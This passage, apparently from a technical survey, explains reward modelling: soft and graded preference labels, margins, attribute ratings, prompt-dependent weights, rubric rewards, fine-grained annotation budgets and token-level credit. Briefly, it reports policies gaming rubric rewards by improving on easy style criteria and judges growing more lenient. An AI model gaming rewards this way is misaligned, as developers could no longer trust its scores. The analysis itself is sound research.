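The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss treats every preference as certain. A developer who wants to keep its strength can replace the label with a number $z$ between 0 and 1, which stands for the share of people who would prefer response A to response B. With $\Delta = r_A - r_B$ for the reward gap, the loss becomes

$$L(\Delta) = -z \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-z)\log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

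If $z = 1$, the second term vanishes and the ordinary loss remains. The derivative shows what training does to the gap:

$$\frac{dL}{d\Delta} = \sigma(\Delta) - z$$

Training widens the gap while the predicted probability $\sigma(\Delta)$ is below $z$ and narrows it when the prediction is above $z$. The best gap is $\Delta = \log\frac{z}{1-z}$, where the two are equal. This is $\log 3$, or about 1.10, for $z = 0.75$, and 0 for a tie ($z = 0.5$). For $z = 1$, there is no best gap, because $\sigma(\Delta)$ stays below 1 however large the gap gets. The push to widen the gap weakens (from 0.12 at a gap of 2 to 0.007 at a gap of 5) but never reverses, so the gap stops growing only when training ends or other pairs counteract the push.

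When several people have judged the same pair, $z$ can simply be the fraction who chose A, as in Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. One person's "slightly better" needs a conversion. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, suggest writing it into the annotation guidelines: "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer this response. Their theory rests on a single condition, marginal unbiasedness:

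$$\mathbb{E}[Z \mid x, y_1, y_2] = P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$$

Here $Z$ is the label a randomly drawn annotator gives. Individual labels can be far off, but their average for a given pair has to equal the share of the population that prefers the first response. Suppose that share is 80%. If annotators can only choose "better" (1) or "worse" (0), the condition holds when 80% say "better". If they can also declare a tie (0.5), it holds when 60% say "better" and 40% say "tie", since 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. The variance of a single label then falls from 0.16 to 0.06, and on a five-level scale with steps of 0.25 it can fall to 0.01.

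Because the loss is linear in $z$, its expected value depends only on the average label. Coarse and fine scales would therefore lead to the same reward model with unlimited data, but a finer scale reduces noise when data is limited. Liu and colleagues prove a version of this for Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely a class of models can fit random noise and appears in standard bounds on the error on new data. Under their condition, the complexity with any graded scale is no higher than with binary labels and no lower than with the exact population shares, though the theorem doesn't give the size of the difference.

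To estimate the size, Liu and colleagues simulated the labels. They took a public set of about 80,000 preference pairs, treated the predictions of a 27-billion-parameter reward model as the true population shares, and drew labels from these shares on several scales. They then trained two small reward models on each version and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response.

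| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact shares | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding the tie. On held-out pairs from the training source, the scales differed by half a point or less. In a second experiment with a fixed number of pairs, replacing up to three quarters of them with ties barely changed accuracy but reduced overconfidence. The Gemma model's loss against the simulated shares fell from 6.48 with no ties to 0.60 with a quarter of the pairs tied, as expected if labels of 0 and 1 drive gaps up without limit.

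These labels met the unbiasedness condition by construction, so the experiment shows how much finer labels would help if human annotators also met it. There is reason to doubt that they do. If everyone finds A slightly better than B, every careful annotator will choose "slightly better", and the average label will be 0.75 even though 100% of people prefer A. The proposed guideline avoids this only by asking annotators to predict other people's opinions instead of reporting their own. The number assigned to "slightly better" is also uncertain. Liu and colleagues use 75% in the guideline and 80% in the simulation, and the plain-language summary of *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* gives 60% as an example. These correspond to reward gaps of 1.10, 1.39 and 0.41.

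In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), one vendor supplied the English-language and coding labels, and another supplied the multilingual labels. The first vendor's labels peak near "better" in both directions, while the second's peak near zero, meaning little or no preference. NVIDIA's researchers suspect that the first vendor trained its annotators to give stronger judgements, though easier multilingual prompts could also explain the difference. If training is the cause, the same label stands for different strengths of preference within a single dataset.

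### Margins and repeated pairs

Meta used strength labels differently for its 2023 chat models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), annotators graded each choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. The reward model then trained on

$$L = -\log \sigma(\Delta - m)$$

where the margin $m$ is larger for stronger preferences. Another option, which Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) at NVIDIA introduced in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, puts the strength outside the logarithm, so that $L = -m \log \sigma(\Delta)$. This scaled loss has the same effect as showing the model a "much better" pair three times and a "slightly better" pair once.

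The methods differ most when the model already has a large gap. The table gives each method's push on a gap of 2, with positive numbers widening the gap. The "slightly better" pair has $z = 0.75$ and $m = 1$, and the "much better" pair has $z = 1$ and $m = 3$.

| Loss | "Slightly better" | "Much better" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +0.12 | +0.12 |
| Soft label | −0.13 | +0.12 |
| Margin | +0.27 | +0.73 |
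| Scaled | +0.12 | +0.36 |

Of the three methods, only soft labels can narrow the gap between the two responses' rewards. A margin makes training keep widening the gap for longer, even when the preference is slight. Scaling changes how much each pair counts, but doesn't set a target for the gap.

Meta reported that the margin made its helpfulness reward model more accurate, mostly on pairs with a clear difference. The Llama 3 team dropped it, which Lambert attributes to diminishing gains at larger scale. According to Liu and colleagues, Llama 3's developers instead merged the two strongest grades and discarded the weaker ones. This wastes annotators' time, but the discarded labels may have held little information. Llama 2's helpfulness model matched annotators' preferences on 80.7% of pairs where they rated one response significantly better, but on only 54.7% of pairs where they rated it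 negligibly better, close to the 50% expected by chance.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* compared three of these losses on the same 6,766 human-labelled pairs. The ordinary and margin losses both reached 91.5% on RewardBench, and the scaled loss reached 92.7%. When the models started from one already trained to predict helpfulness, the order was similar (92.7%, 93.0% and 93.7%). A one-point difference is small for a single benchmark, particularly one that NVIDIA later abandoned because top models exceeded 95% and the formatting of some items gave away the answer. The comparison also left out soft labels. An earlier study, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), tested them and found that, on pairs with strong preferences, margins alone helped only a little, but combining them with soft labels was particularly effective. These results are reasonable evidence that using preference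 strength helps somewhat, but they don't show which method is best.

### Five ratings and a set of weights

Attribute ratings don't need to be converted into numbers, as comparisons do. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, had at least three people rate each response from 0 to 4 on five attributes. They then attached a layer with five outputs to a language model and trained it by regression to minimize the squared difference between each output and the corresponding human rating.

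The rating format alone doesn't make a good reward model. NVIDIA's team trained Llama 3 70B in the same way on HelpSteer2 and on the original HelpSteer, which has the same five attributes but only one annotator per response. The model scored 88.8% on RewardBench with HelpSteer2 and 66.1% with HelpSteer. HelpSteer2 also had responses from stronger and more varied models, so its extra annotators don't account for the whole gain, but the team considered agreement between annotators crucial and excluded about half of all annotations to improve it.

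One advantage of regression over the Bradley-Terry loss is that its scores are meant to be comparable across prompts. A 3 for helpfulness is supposed to mean "mostly helpful" for every prompt. *Poolwise* (2026) reports that differences between prompts account for about 2% of the variation in people's helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2's training data, but 57% of the variation in the scores of an NVIDIA Bradley-Terry model trained on the matching preferences.

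The policy still needs one reward. For this, the HelpSteer2 team computed a "goodness score":

$$0.65 \times \text{helpfulness} + 0.8 \times \text{correctness} + 0.45 \times \text{coherence}$$

The other two attributes, complexity and verbosity, got no weight. The researchers, not the annotators, chose the weights that best separated preferred from rejected responses in RewardBench, the benchmark they also used to evaluate the reward model. The individual weights are hard to interpret because helpfulness and correctness ratings have a correlation of 0.94, which makes their two weights act roughly like a single weight of 1.45 on getting the facts right.

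The weight on verbosity can decide which answer wins. Take the two earlier answers about atmospheric gases, the short one that gets the third gas wrong and the accurate one that rambles. Suppose annotators rate them as follows:

| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer with an error | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Accurate, rambling answer | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

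| Weight on verbosity | Short answer with an error | Accurate, rambling answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 | 6.5 |
| −0.5 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| −0.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

The order flips at a verbosity weight of −0.6, because the accurate answer leads by 1.8 before the penalty and is 3 points more verbose. The ratings are the same in all three rows. A developer who raises the penalty from 0.5 to 0.7 to stop a policy from padding its answers also causes the reward to rank an answer with a false statement above an accurate one with two tedious paragraphs.

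### Why NVIDIA stopped relying on attribute ratings

NVIDIA's next round of data made the weights unnecessary. *HelpSteer2-Preference* added graded preferences to the same responses and found that a regression model trained on helpfulness alone scored slightly higher on RewardBench than one trained on all five attributes (93.0% against 92.4%). The best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch scored 92.7%, so choosing ratings or preferences made almost no difference. Each format still held some information that the other lacked. Annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, and the strongest model was trained first on the ratings and then on the preferences.

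For HelpSteer3, annotators compared two responses on the scale from −3 to 3 and gave a reason in one or two sentences. The researchers averaged the three closest judgements, rounded the result, left out ties and trained with the scaled loss. An overall preference lets each annotator weigh the qualities case by case, so the researchers don't have to set weights, but it doesn't show how the annotator weighed them. Wang and Dong's team had argued that a model which predicts verbosity separately can tell length apart from quality. A HelpSteer3 model trained on the English-language data without this separation was much less accurate when the wrong answer was longer. It picked the correct answer 59.8% of the time in those cases, compared with 84.6% when both answers were concise. The multilingual model, trained on the same kind of label, fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%, so the annotators' habits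 or the choice of prompts probably matter as much as the label format.

### Weights that depend on the prompt

If fixed weights are too rigid, a model can learn which weights to use when. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM, a reward model that does this in three stages.

A regression layer on top of a frozen 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model first predicts 19 attributes, whose ratings come from eight datasets. Most of these attributes rise with verbosity, so any positive weighting would reward length. ArmoRM therefore subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each attribute:

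$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}$$

The researchers choose each $\lambda_i$ so that the corrected attribute has zero correlation with verbosity over a reference dataset. Finally, a small gating network reads the model's internal representation of the prompt and outputs 19 weights that are never negative and add up to 1. The reward is the weighted sum

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\, r_i'(x,y)$$

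The gate takes only the prompt $x$ as input, so all responses to that prompt get the same weights. It can put most of the weight on safety for a request that could easily lead to unsafe text, and more on helpfulness and correctness for a mathematics problem. It learns these weights from ordinary preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, while the rest of the model stays fixed.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model that supplied its frozen layers and 89.3 for NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 model, which is more than 40 times larger. It is unclear how much the gate contributed to ArmoRM's score, because ArmoRM also used more kinds of data and a correction for length, and the published comparison has no version with fixed weights.

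### Written criteria as a reward

A rubric replaces general attributes with criteria written for a particular prompt. The usual arrangement, as described in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), gives each criterion $k$ a weight $w_k$, which is negative if the criterion describes a flaw. With $g_k = 1$ if the AI judge finds that the criterion holds and $g_k = 0$ if not, the reward is

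$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k|\,(1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

For the question about gases, a rubric might give 4 points for putting argon third, 3 for naming nitrogen and oxygen in the right order, and −3 for more than one sentence of background. The short answer with the error earns (3 + 3)/10 = 0.6, and the accurate, rambling one earns (4 + 3)/10 = 0.7. An empty answer earns 0.3, because it gets 3 points for containing no background. *MetaRubric* (2026) subtracts those 3 points from both the score and the total, which gives the three answers 0.43, 0.57 and 0. This correction doesn't change the ranking within a prompt, so it matters only for comparing scores across prompts.

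People can contribute to such a reward at several points, but a "human-written rubric" may involve them only in writing the criteria. In one *Autorubric* (2026) experiment, experts had curated an average of 7.4 criteria per prompt, but Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave all the verdicts. The score also depends on the judge. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), one AI judge gave an untrained model's answers 54.1 points and another gave the same answers 33.7, although they ranked a set of eleven models in nearly the same order. Two judges also disagreed on whether answers met individual criteria that physicians had written. The more lenient judge marked 27.5% of these criteria as met when the stricter one did not, and this share rose to about 45% after a policy had trained against a rubric reward.

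*Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth, 2026) takes three criteria for good writing advice from earlier research: the advice should address the story's biggest problem, be specific to the story, and be possible to act on. People had already rated 1,920 pieces of advice on each criterion. The researchers trained one small scorer per criterion on these ratings and averaged the three scores to get the reward. People's judgements of actual responses therefore determine the scores, and only the equal weights come from the researchers. The scorers' correlation with human ratings is 0.87 for specificity but 0.54 for addressing the biggest problem, so a third of the reward comes from a much noisier measurement.

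Criteria can also come from what annotators write. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) started from paragraph-length comments that more than 7,000 people had written about responses in HelpSteer3. A language model, DeepSeek V3, extracted principles from each comment, such as "code readability", along with a yes or no for whether the response met each principle and the words in the comment that supported that answer. The researchers dropped "partially" answers, reasoning that annotators mean different things by "slightly" or "moderately". They also kept a principle only if each of the other annotators had mentioned something similar, which left about 100,000 of 1.2 million principles. In a check of 126 examples, the majority of three human readers agreed with the extraction 88.9% of the time.

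The resulting reward model takes a prompt, a response and a principle, and predicts whether the response satisfies that principle. Both the criteria and the verdicts in its training data come from people, through a language model. Users can choose the principle when they run the reward model, so the weights don't have to be set in advance. With matched data, these models outperformed Bradley-Terry models. However, the strict filter removes any concern that only one annotator raised, and some of those concerns may have been right.

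### Can a weighted sum express how people trade qualities off?

The weighted sum remains the general formula in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026). With fixed weights, attributes trade off at the same rate in every answer to every prompt. If correctness has a weight of 0.8 and verbosity −0.5, one extra point of correctness always offsets 1.6 extra points of verbosity.

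A fixed weighted sum of attribute ratings cannot match every user's preferences. Suppose one user wants a one-line reply and another wants a thorough explanation. Each gets two answers, the second rated one point higher for correctness and three points higher for verbosity. The first user may well prefer the shorter answer and the second user the longer one, but a fixed weighted sum gives the same reward gap in both cases, so it must get one of them wrong. ArmoRM's prompt-dependent weights solve this problem if what the user wants can be inferred from the prompt. Otherwise, the weights would have to depend on the user. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) similarly uses the HelpSteer2 attributes to define many different targets instead of one.

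Weights that depend on the prompt still fail when qualities interact. For one medical question, people might prefer a detailed answer to a brief one if both are correct, because the detail is useful, but prefer the brief one if both are wrong, because it misleads less. If the answers in each pair differ only in detail, and by the same amount, the reward difference is the weight on detail multiplied by the same number in both pairs. Its sign is therefore the same in both, so the model can't rank both pairs correctly, whatever the gate outputs for this prompt. Letting the weights depend on the response as well would fix this. But a reward model flexible enough to do that can represent almost any scoring rule, and a developer can no longer learn much from its weights about which qualities it rewards.

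Some developers write rules by hand for the most serious interactions between criteria. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which concerns answers about images, a confirmed violation of a "pitfall" criterion cancels the credit for the final answer and for the positive criteria. *RUBAS* (2026), on the safety of AI agents, gives a whole dimension a penalty score if the agent breaks one strict rule. Such vetoes are meant to keep good style from offsetting a dangerous mistake, as it can when scores are simply added. Policies tend to improve most on the criteria that are easiest to satisfy. In *Autorubric*'s experiment, the policy improved most on style, phrasing and format, while it continued to fail some of the criteria about content and facts.

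*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) questions the sum for a different reason. It treats criteria like exam questions, as evidence about one underlying quality, and gives more weight to those that better distinguish the current responses. With a small policy, this beat standard training by an average of 1.7 points over four datasets. The approach makes sense if all the criteria measure the same thing. But it doesn't determine how much brevity should count relative to accuracy, because a criterion can distinguish responses well and still matter little to the person who asked.

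Learning the weights from people's choices is the best available way to set them, but ArmoRM's gate learns from overall preferences, which brings back the difficulty of comparing whole responses with several kinds of fault. The gate has far less to learn from these preferences than an ordinary reward model does, because the attribute scores are already fixed and it learns only their relative importance. That should make it less sensitive to noise in individual choices. But if annotators consistently favour longer answers for some kinds of prompt, the gate can learn that preference by shifting weight to attributes that still correlate with length on those prompts.

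## Is finer human feedback worth collecting?

Most comparisons so far did not hold the cost of annotation fixed. A developer with a fixed budget who wants more detail about each response can collect feedback on fewer responses. Few studies test whether that trade is worthwhile, and the most direct tests use images and video, not text. They suggest that the extra detail is worth collecting when developers ask about the things that drive people's preferences, but can make a reward model worse when they don't.

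### Twelve attributes against one overall score

In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (2024), Collins, Kim and colleagues trained reward models for systems that generate images from written prompts. They started with about 5,000 generated images. Nine people had rated each image from 1 to 4 for how well it suited a purpose, such as a phone background or a presentation slide. The team averaged each image's ratings and used the averages to split the images into good and bad.

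The coarse reward model was a small neural network that predicted this label directly. The fine-grained version first predicted up to twelve attributes. Eight described the image (distorted, photorealistic, bright, captivating, chaotic, visually compelling, disturbing and funny), and four described how well its objects and their properties, actions and relations matched the prompt. A linear layer then learned from people's overall ratings how much weight to give each attribute.

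The coarse model predicted people's ratings of new images more accurately. It was also cheaper for the same accuracy, assuming each attribute costs as much to label as the overall score.

However, the attribute labels came from existing AI models rather than people, so the fine-grained reward model got no extra information about what people liked. Its final score also depended only on the predicted attributes, so it lost anything else that people cared about. The result is therefore weak evidence against collecting attribute ratings from people, and better evidence against basing a reward only on a short list of attributes that the developer has guessed. Collins and colleagues suggest several explanations: the AI labels may not match human judgement, averaging over different purposes may have blurred the target, the linear layer may be too simple, or the attributes may add nothing here.

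The coarse model's lead disappeared in a second test. The team scored images from another generator with both reward models and picked 194 pairs on which the models strongly disagreed. Three people judged each pair. They preferred the coarse model's choice in 25.6% of votes and the fine-grained model's choice in 24.9%, and were unsure in the other 49.5%. For five of the eight image attributes, people were unsure even more often. They couldn't say which image was more chaotic in 73.9% of votes, or which was funnier in 98.6%, so paying people to rate how funny these images are would yield almost no information.

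In another experiment, the team replaced people's ratings with a decision tree that labelled an image good or bad based on whether it was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. A fine-grained model trained on these three attributes beat the coarse one. Adding the other five attributes made little difference. Training on those five alone made performance drop sharply, even though the linear layer shifted weight to related attributes such as "captivating". Real preferences are unlikely to follow a three-question tree, so this shows only that fine-grained feedback can help under ideal conditions. Still, it suggests that leaving out an important attribute does more damage than including a useless one, which mostly wastes money.

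### When people supply the detail

*VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used a similar two-stage design with human labels. Trained annotators described 48,000 images and 33,000 videos by choosing from graded options, such as those from "very clear" to "completely blurry". The researchers turned these choices into yes-or-no questions, 61 per image and 64 per video, and trained a model to answer them. They then fitted a weight for each question to people's overall preferences.

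On six-second videos, the resulting reward model agreed with people's preferences 72.1% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the best alternative. But on one image benchmark it scored 81.7%, behind an existing model's 83.5%. Accuracy rose as the team added questions. Once a model can recognize the right qualities, learning how people weigh them against each other seems to take little data. On the same image benchmark, 200 preference pairs gave 77.6% accuracy, and performance levelled off at 81.3% with 4,000.

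Recognizing the qualities took much more annotation, though. Xu and colleagues count 5 million annotations, against 0.2 million for the main rival video dataset, so the comparison was not between equal amounts of annotation. The count also overstates how detailed the data is, because it includes multiple questions derived from a single choice. Annotators made about 18 choices per image and 20 per video, or roughly 1.5 million in total. Counting derived questions also inflates the reported 89% consistency between annotators. If one annotator chooses "clear" and another "ordinary", they disagree on only one of the four questions derived from that choice.

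*DenseDPO* (2025), by Wu, Kag and colleagues, is the closest thing to a fair test with human labels. It tuned a video generator directly on preferences. Annotators compared 30,000 pairs of five-second clips and gave each pair one label. They also labelled each second separately for 10,000 of those pairs, which took about as much time in total as giving all 30,000 pairs a single label. Both clips in a pair were made by adding noise to the same real video and regenerating it, so they had similar motion and matched up second by second.

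In over 60% of the pairs, each clip was better for part of the time. A single label for the whole pair would have rewarded the winner's bad seconds too, or ended in a tie. Only about a third of the whole-clip comparisons gave a usable preference, while more than 80% of the pairs labelled second by second had at least one usable segment. The table shows the tuned generators' scores from *VisionReward*'s model, where higher is better.

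| Labels used for training | Match to prompt | Visual quality | Consistency over time | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per clip pair | 0.843 | 0.341 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| One per second | 0.863 | 0.376 | 0.632 | 0.680 |
| Majority of the per-second labels | 0.847 | 0.342 | 0.608 | 0.645 |
| One per second, half the labels | 0.806 | 0.305 | 0.589 | 0.655 |
| One per second, 20% flipped | 0.846 | 0.368 | 0.602 | 0.678 |
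| One per second, 40% flipped | 0.782 | 0.250 | 0.556 | 0.668 |

The third row shows that almost all of the advantage disappeared when the team collapsed the per-second labels into one majority label per pair. The benefit therefore came from knowing where in the video the preferences applied, not from annotators being more careful with short clips. On every dimension, human judges also preferred the videos from per-second training.

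This is good evidence that localized feedback can be worth collecting. However, the method requires lining up the two clips, and two independently written answers have no matching sentences to line up. The nearest equivalent in text is the set of successively edited answers that CH-Wang and colleagues used.

### What a fixed budget buys

Detailed feedback gives a developer more information per response, but the same budget covers fewer responses. Annotators can also make a mistake on each additional question, and the answer is useful only if the question is about something that affects people's preferences.

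A rough, illustrative calculation with some real inputs shows how these effects combine. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one human preference pair costs $1.30, so $13,000 buys 10,000 pairs. In the study by Collins and colleagues, annotators took an average of 52.7 seconds to say which of two images they preferred and 186 seconds to answer all eight attribute questions. Asking the overall question and all eight attribute questions would therefore cost about 4.5 times as much as asking the overall question alone, and the same budget would cover about 2,200 pairs. If the developer knew in advance which three attributes mattered and asked only about those alongside the overall question, it would cover about 4,300.

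Labels also have to be discounted for errors. If an annotator answers a two-way question correctly with probability $p$, the answer is worth $(2p-1)^2$ of an error-free one, by a standard approximation. An answer that is right 75% of the time is therefore worth 0.25 of an error-free one, and an answer that is right 50% of the time is worth nothing. Suppose overall choices are right 75% of the time and an error-free answer to any relevant question is equally useful.

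| What annotators answer | Pairs | Relevant attributes | Attribute answers correct | Equivalent error-free answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall choice only | 10,000 | – | – | 2,500 |
| Overall choice and eight attributes | 2,200 | 3 | 85% | 3,800 |
| Overall choice and eight attributes | 2,200 | 3 | 70% | 1,600 |
| Overall choice and eight attributes | 2,200 | 1 | 85% | 1,600 |
| Overall choice and three attributes | 4,300 | 3 | 85% | 7,400 |

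In the second row, for example, the 2,200 overall choices are worth 550 error-free answers, and the 6,600 relevant attribute answers are worth 0.49 each, or about 3,200. Attribute questions are more useful in that case, but less useful than overall choices if annotators answer them less reliably or if only one attribute matters. Knowing which questions to ask nearly doubles the value of the feedback, so a small pilot study to find them could easily be worthwhile.

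The calculation probably overestimates the value of detailed feedback, because several answers about the same response overlap and a reward model also needs variety. It may also overestimate the harm from errors. By this approximation, flipping 20% of labels should be worse than discarding half of them, but in *DenseDPO* flipping did less damage on every measure in the table. The result also depends heavily on how much time the detail takes. Marking spans added only 9% to annotation time in the study by CH-Wang and colleagues, so at that rate the same budget would cover about 9,200 pairs.

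Banerjee and colleagues also compared human preference pairs with synthetic ones at equal cost. AI models generated and labelled each synthetic pair for one to two cents. On helpfulness, synthetic data produced most of its improvement within the first few hundred dollars and then levelled off. At $1,000, the 769 human pairs from HelpSteer3 barely improved the models. Human data overtook the best synthetic result only at $13,000, and only for two of the three models. On summarization, human data did not catch up at any budget tested.

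The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the human and synthetic datasets contained different responses and each model first learned to imitate the preferred ones. An AI judge also decided which final answers were better, although it agreed with two human annotators on 72% and 76% of the helpfulness comparisons, not far below the 80% agreement between the two people. Even so, small sets of coarse human comparisons look like poor value. Nobody in this experiment collected detailed human feedback, which might still catch up at a lower cost.

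### Can a model supply the detail instead?

Breaking a judgement into smaller parts can help AI judges too. In *DenseDPO*, OpenAI's o3 model matched people's preferences on 53% of whole clips, barely better than chance, but on 70% of one-second segments. Training on o3's segment labels worked nearly as well as training on human ones (0.368 against 0.376 for visual quality), but used 5.5 times as many videos.

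Another option is to leave the labels coarse and get the detail from the reward model. Nikulkov does this with temporally coherent reward modelling, which trains the score at each token to predict the score of the finished response. If $r_k$ is the reward model's output after token $k$ and $r_K$ is its final output, the aim is

$$r_k = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r_K \mid x, y_{0..k}\,\big]$$

The score at each token should be the average final score over the ways the response might continue. Suppose that an answer about atmospheric gases has reached "the third most common gas is". In the training data, three quarters of the answers that begin this way continue with "argon" and end with a score of 2. The rest continue with "carbon dioxide" and end with −2. The score at this point should be $0.75 \times 2 + 0.25 \times (-2) = 1$. If the next word is "argon", the score rises by 1, and if it is "carbon",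 the score falls by 3. These changes are the token-level rewards. Their sum plus the score at the first token equals the final score.

To train such a model, Nikulkov adds two penalties for each response to the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$L = L_{\text{BT}} + \sum_{y \in \{\text{chosen},\,\text{rejected}\}} \left[\, 0.01 \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \big(r_k - \bar r_K\big)^2 + 0.1 \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \big(r_k - \bar r_{k+1}\big)^2 \right]$$

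The first penalty pulls each intermediate score towards the final one. The model has no access to the rest of the response when it gives an intermediate score, so it minimizes the expected squared error by predicting the average final score, which is 1 in the example. The second penalty pulls each score towards the next one, which keeps scores steady when a token adds no new information. Training treats the barred scores as fixed targets, so it adjusts the earlier scores without pulling the later ones towards them. People still provide only one preference per pair.

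At the halfway point of a response, the penalties raised accuracy from 51.1% to 84.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 52.3% to 57.6% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on complete responses barely changed for either. In one example, a response listing the first ten Fibonacci numbers had 10 where 8 belonged. The new model's score dropped sharply at the wrong number and partly recovered as correct numbers followed, while the ordinary model's scores fluctuated throughout.

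These scores predict how a response will turn out rather than judge the part already written, so a sound opening can get a low score if similar openings usually led to bad answers. The predictions are approximate, and they can become less accurate as the policy's writing becomes less like the training data. On ProcessBench, the method only slightly outperformed others that learn from final answers alone.

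So far, the benefit for tuning policies is that training takes less memory and time, because the same network can serve as both the reward model and PPO's value model. Sharing the network reduced peak memory use by 27% and the time per training step by 19%. In a variant that trained a small add-on for the value predictions, the resulting policy's answers were about as good as an ordinary policy's. An AI judge preferred them 33.7% of the time and the ordinary policy's answers 34.3% of the time, and the other comparisons were tied or depended on the order of presentation.

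Gradient attribution can derive token-level rewards from a judge's verdict on a whole answer. In *Grad2Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ask an AI judge whether an answer meets a written criterion. One backward pass then estimates how strongly each token contributed to the verdict, and the method divides the reward among the tokens in proportion to a normalized version of these estimates. This raised a small Qwen model's score on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, from 32.2 before training to 44.5, compared with 39.5 for training with one reward per answer. It also needed 1.7 to 1.9 times fewer steps to match ordinary training. The result depends heavily on how contributions are measured, since two simpler measures based only on the size of the gradient scored 38.7 and 38.0, slightly below the single reward. The method also divides rewards only for criteria that the judge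 considers met, so it does not show why an answer failed to meet one.

*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to reward models that score reasoning steps. It defines a token's influence as the change in the step's score when an empty token replaces it, and approximates this for all tokens in one pass. Tokens with more influence get a larger share of the step's reward or penalty. On seven mathematics benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 48.0% with rewards for final answers only, 50.6% with step rewards added, and 53.8% when the method also divided the step rewards among tokens. With a weaker step-level reward model, the full method's average fell to 50.0%. The method ignores whether a token raised or lowered the score, because a version that took this into account did worse (52.6%).

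These methods can show which parts of a text changed its score. This can reveal people's preferences if the reward model has learned from whole-response choices to penalise false statements. But the methods can't recover a human judgement that nobody collected. If annotators missed the error about carbon dioxide, and nothing else in the training data exposed it, the score contains no penalty to trace back to those words. If the reward model has learned to score long answers higher, accurate attribution will credit the padding. And when an annotator rejects an answer for its condescending tone without saying so, attribution can show which words lowered the reward model's score, but not whether those words bothered the annotator.

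## How consistent are annotators, and why do they disagree?

Every method so far starts from labels that people gave, and we can't tell from a label alone why someone gave it. An annotator who picks the worse of two answers may have made a mistake, guessed because the answers seemed equally good, understood "better" differently from everyone else, or held an opinion that most people don't share. Ordinary training treats all four cases alike, but the difference matters because correcting a mistake improves the data, while "correcting" an opinion removes someone's view from it. Guessing is the easiest to detect, because it only requires having one person judge the same pair twice.

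### Judging the same pair twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), an October study of chatbots that remember their users, includes such a test. Its 87 participants built personal profiles from their ChatGPT histories and added recent life events. A language model then answered some of their past questions twice, once with nine of these personal details and once without. Participants rated which answer they would rather receive on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Consistency should be easier under these conditions, because people know what they meant by their own questions and the researchers had picked pairs with substantial differences.

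Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of their pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases, or 68.0%. When they had first called an answer "much better", they preferred it again 73.9% of the time (34 of 46), compared with 58.6% for "slightly better" (17 of 29). With groups this small, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in six. The test is also slightly strict, because it counts a change from "slightly better" to "about the same" as a mismatch. The researchers still considered the slight preferences too unreliable and evaluated their reward models only on "much better" pairs.

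A repeat rate of 73.9% limits how accurate any reward model can be on such data, but the limit isn't necessarily 73.9%. Suppose that each time a person judges a pair, they pick their usual favourite with probability $q$. Two judgements then match with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

which equals 0.739 when $q$ is about 0.85. A model that always predicted the usual favourite would match a single judgement 85% of the time. At the other extreme, people could be perfectly consistent on 48% of pairs and toss a coin on the rest. That gives the same repeat rate, but the best possible accuracy is then only 74%. The study's own reward model, which learned from other participants how much weight to give features such as length and unwarranted personal assumptions, reached 72.8%. It could be almost at the limit or twelve points below it.

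Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model trained on other preference data, did much worse. It matched users' choices 58.8% of the time when it saw only the question and the answers. With the personal details added to its input, it fell to 52.9%, below the 55.0% that a model would get by always choosing the answer without personal details. Given the details, Skywork chose the personalized answer in 81.1% of pairs, while users chose it in 45.0%. Random inconsistency in users' choices can explain some of the model's low accuracy, but not why it chose personalized answers so often.

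### Similar prompts, different scores

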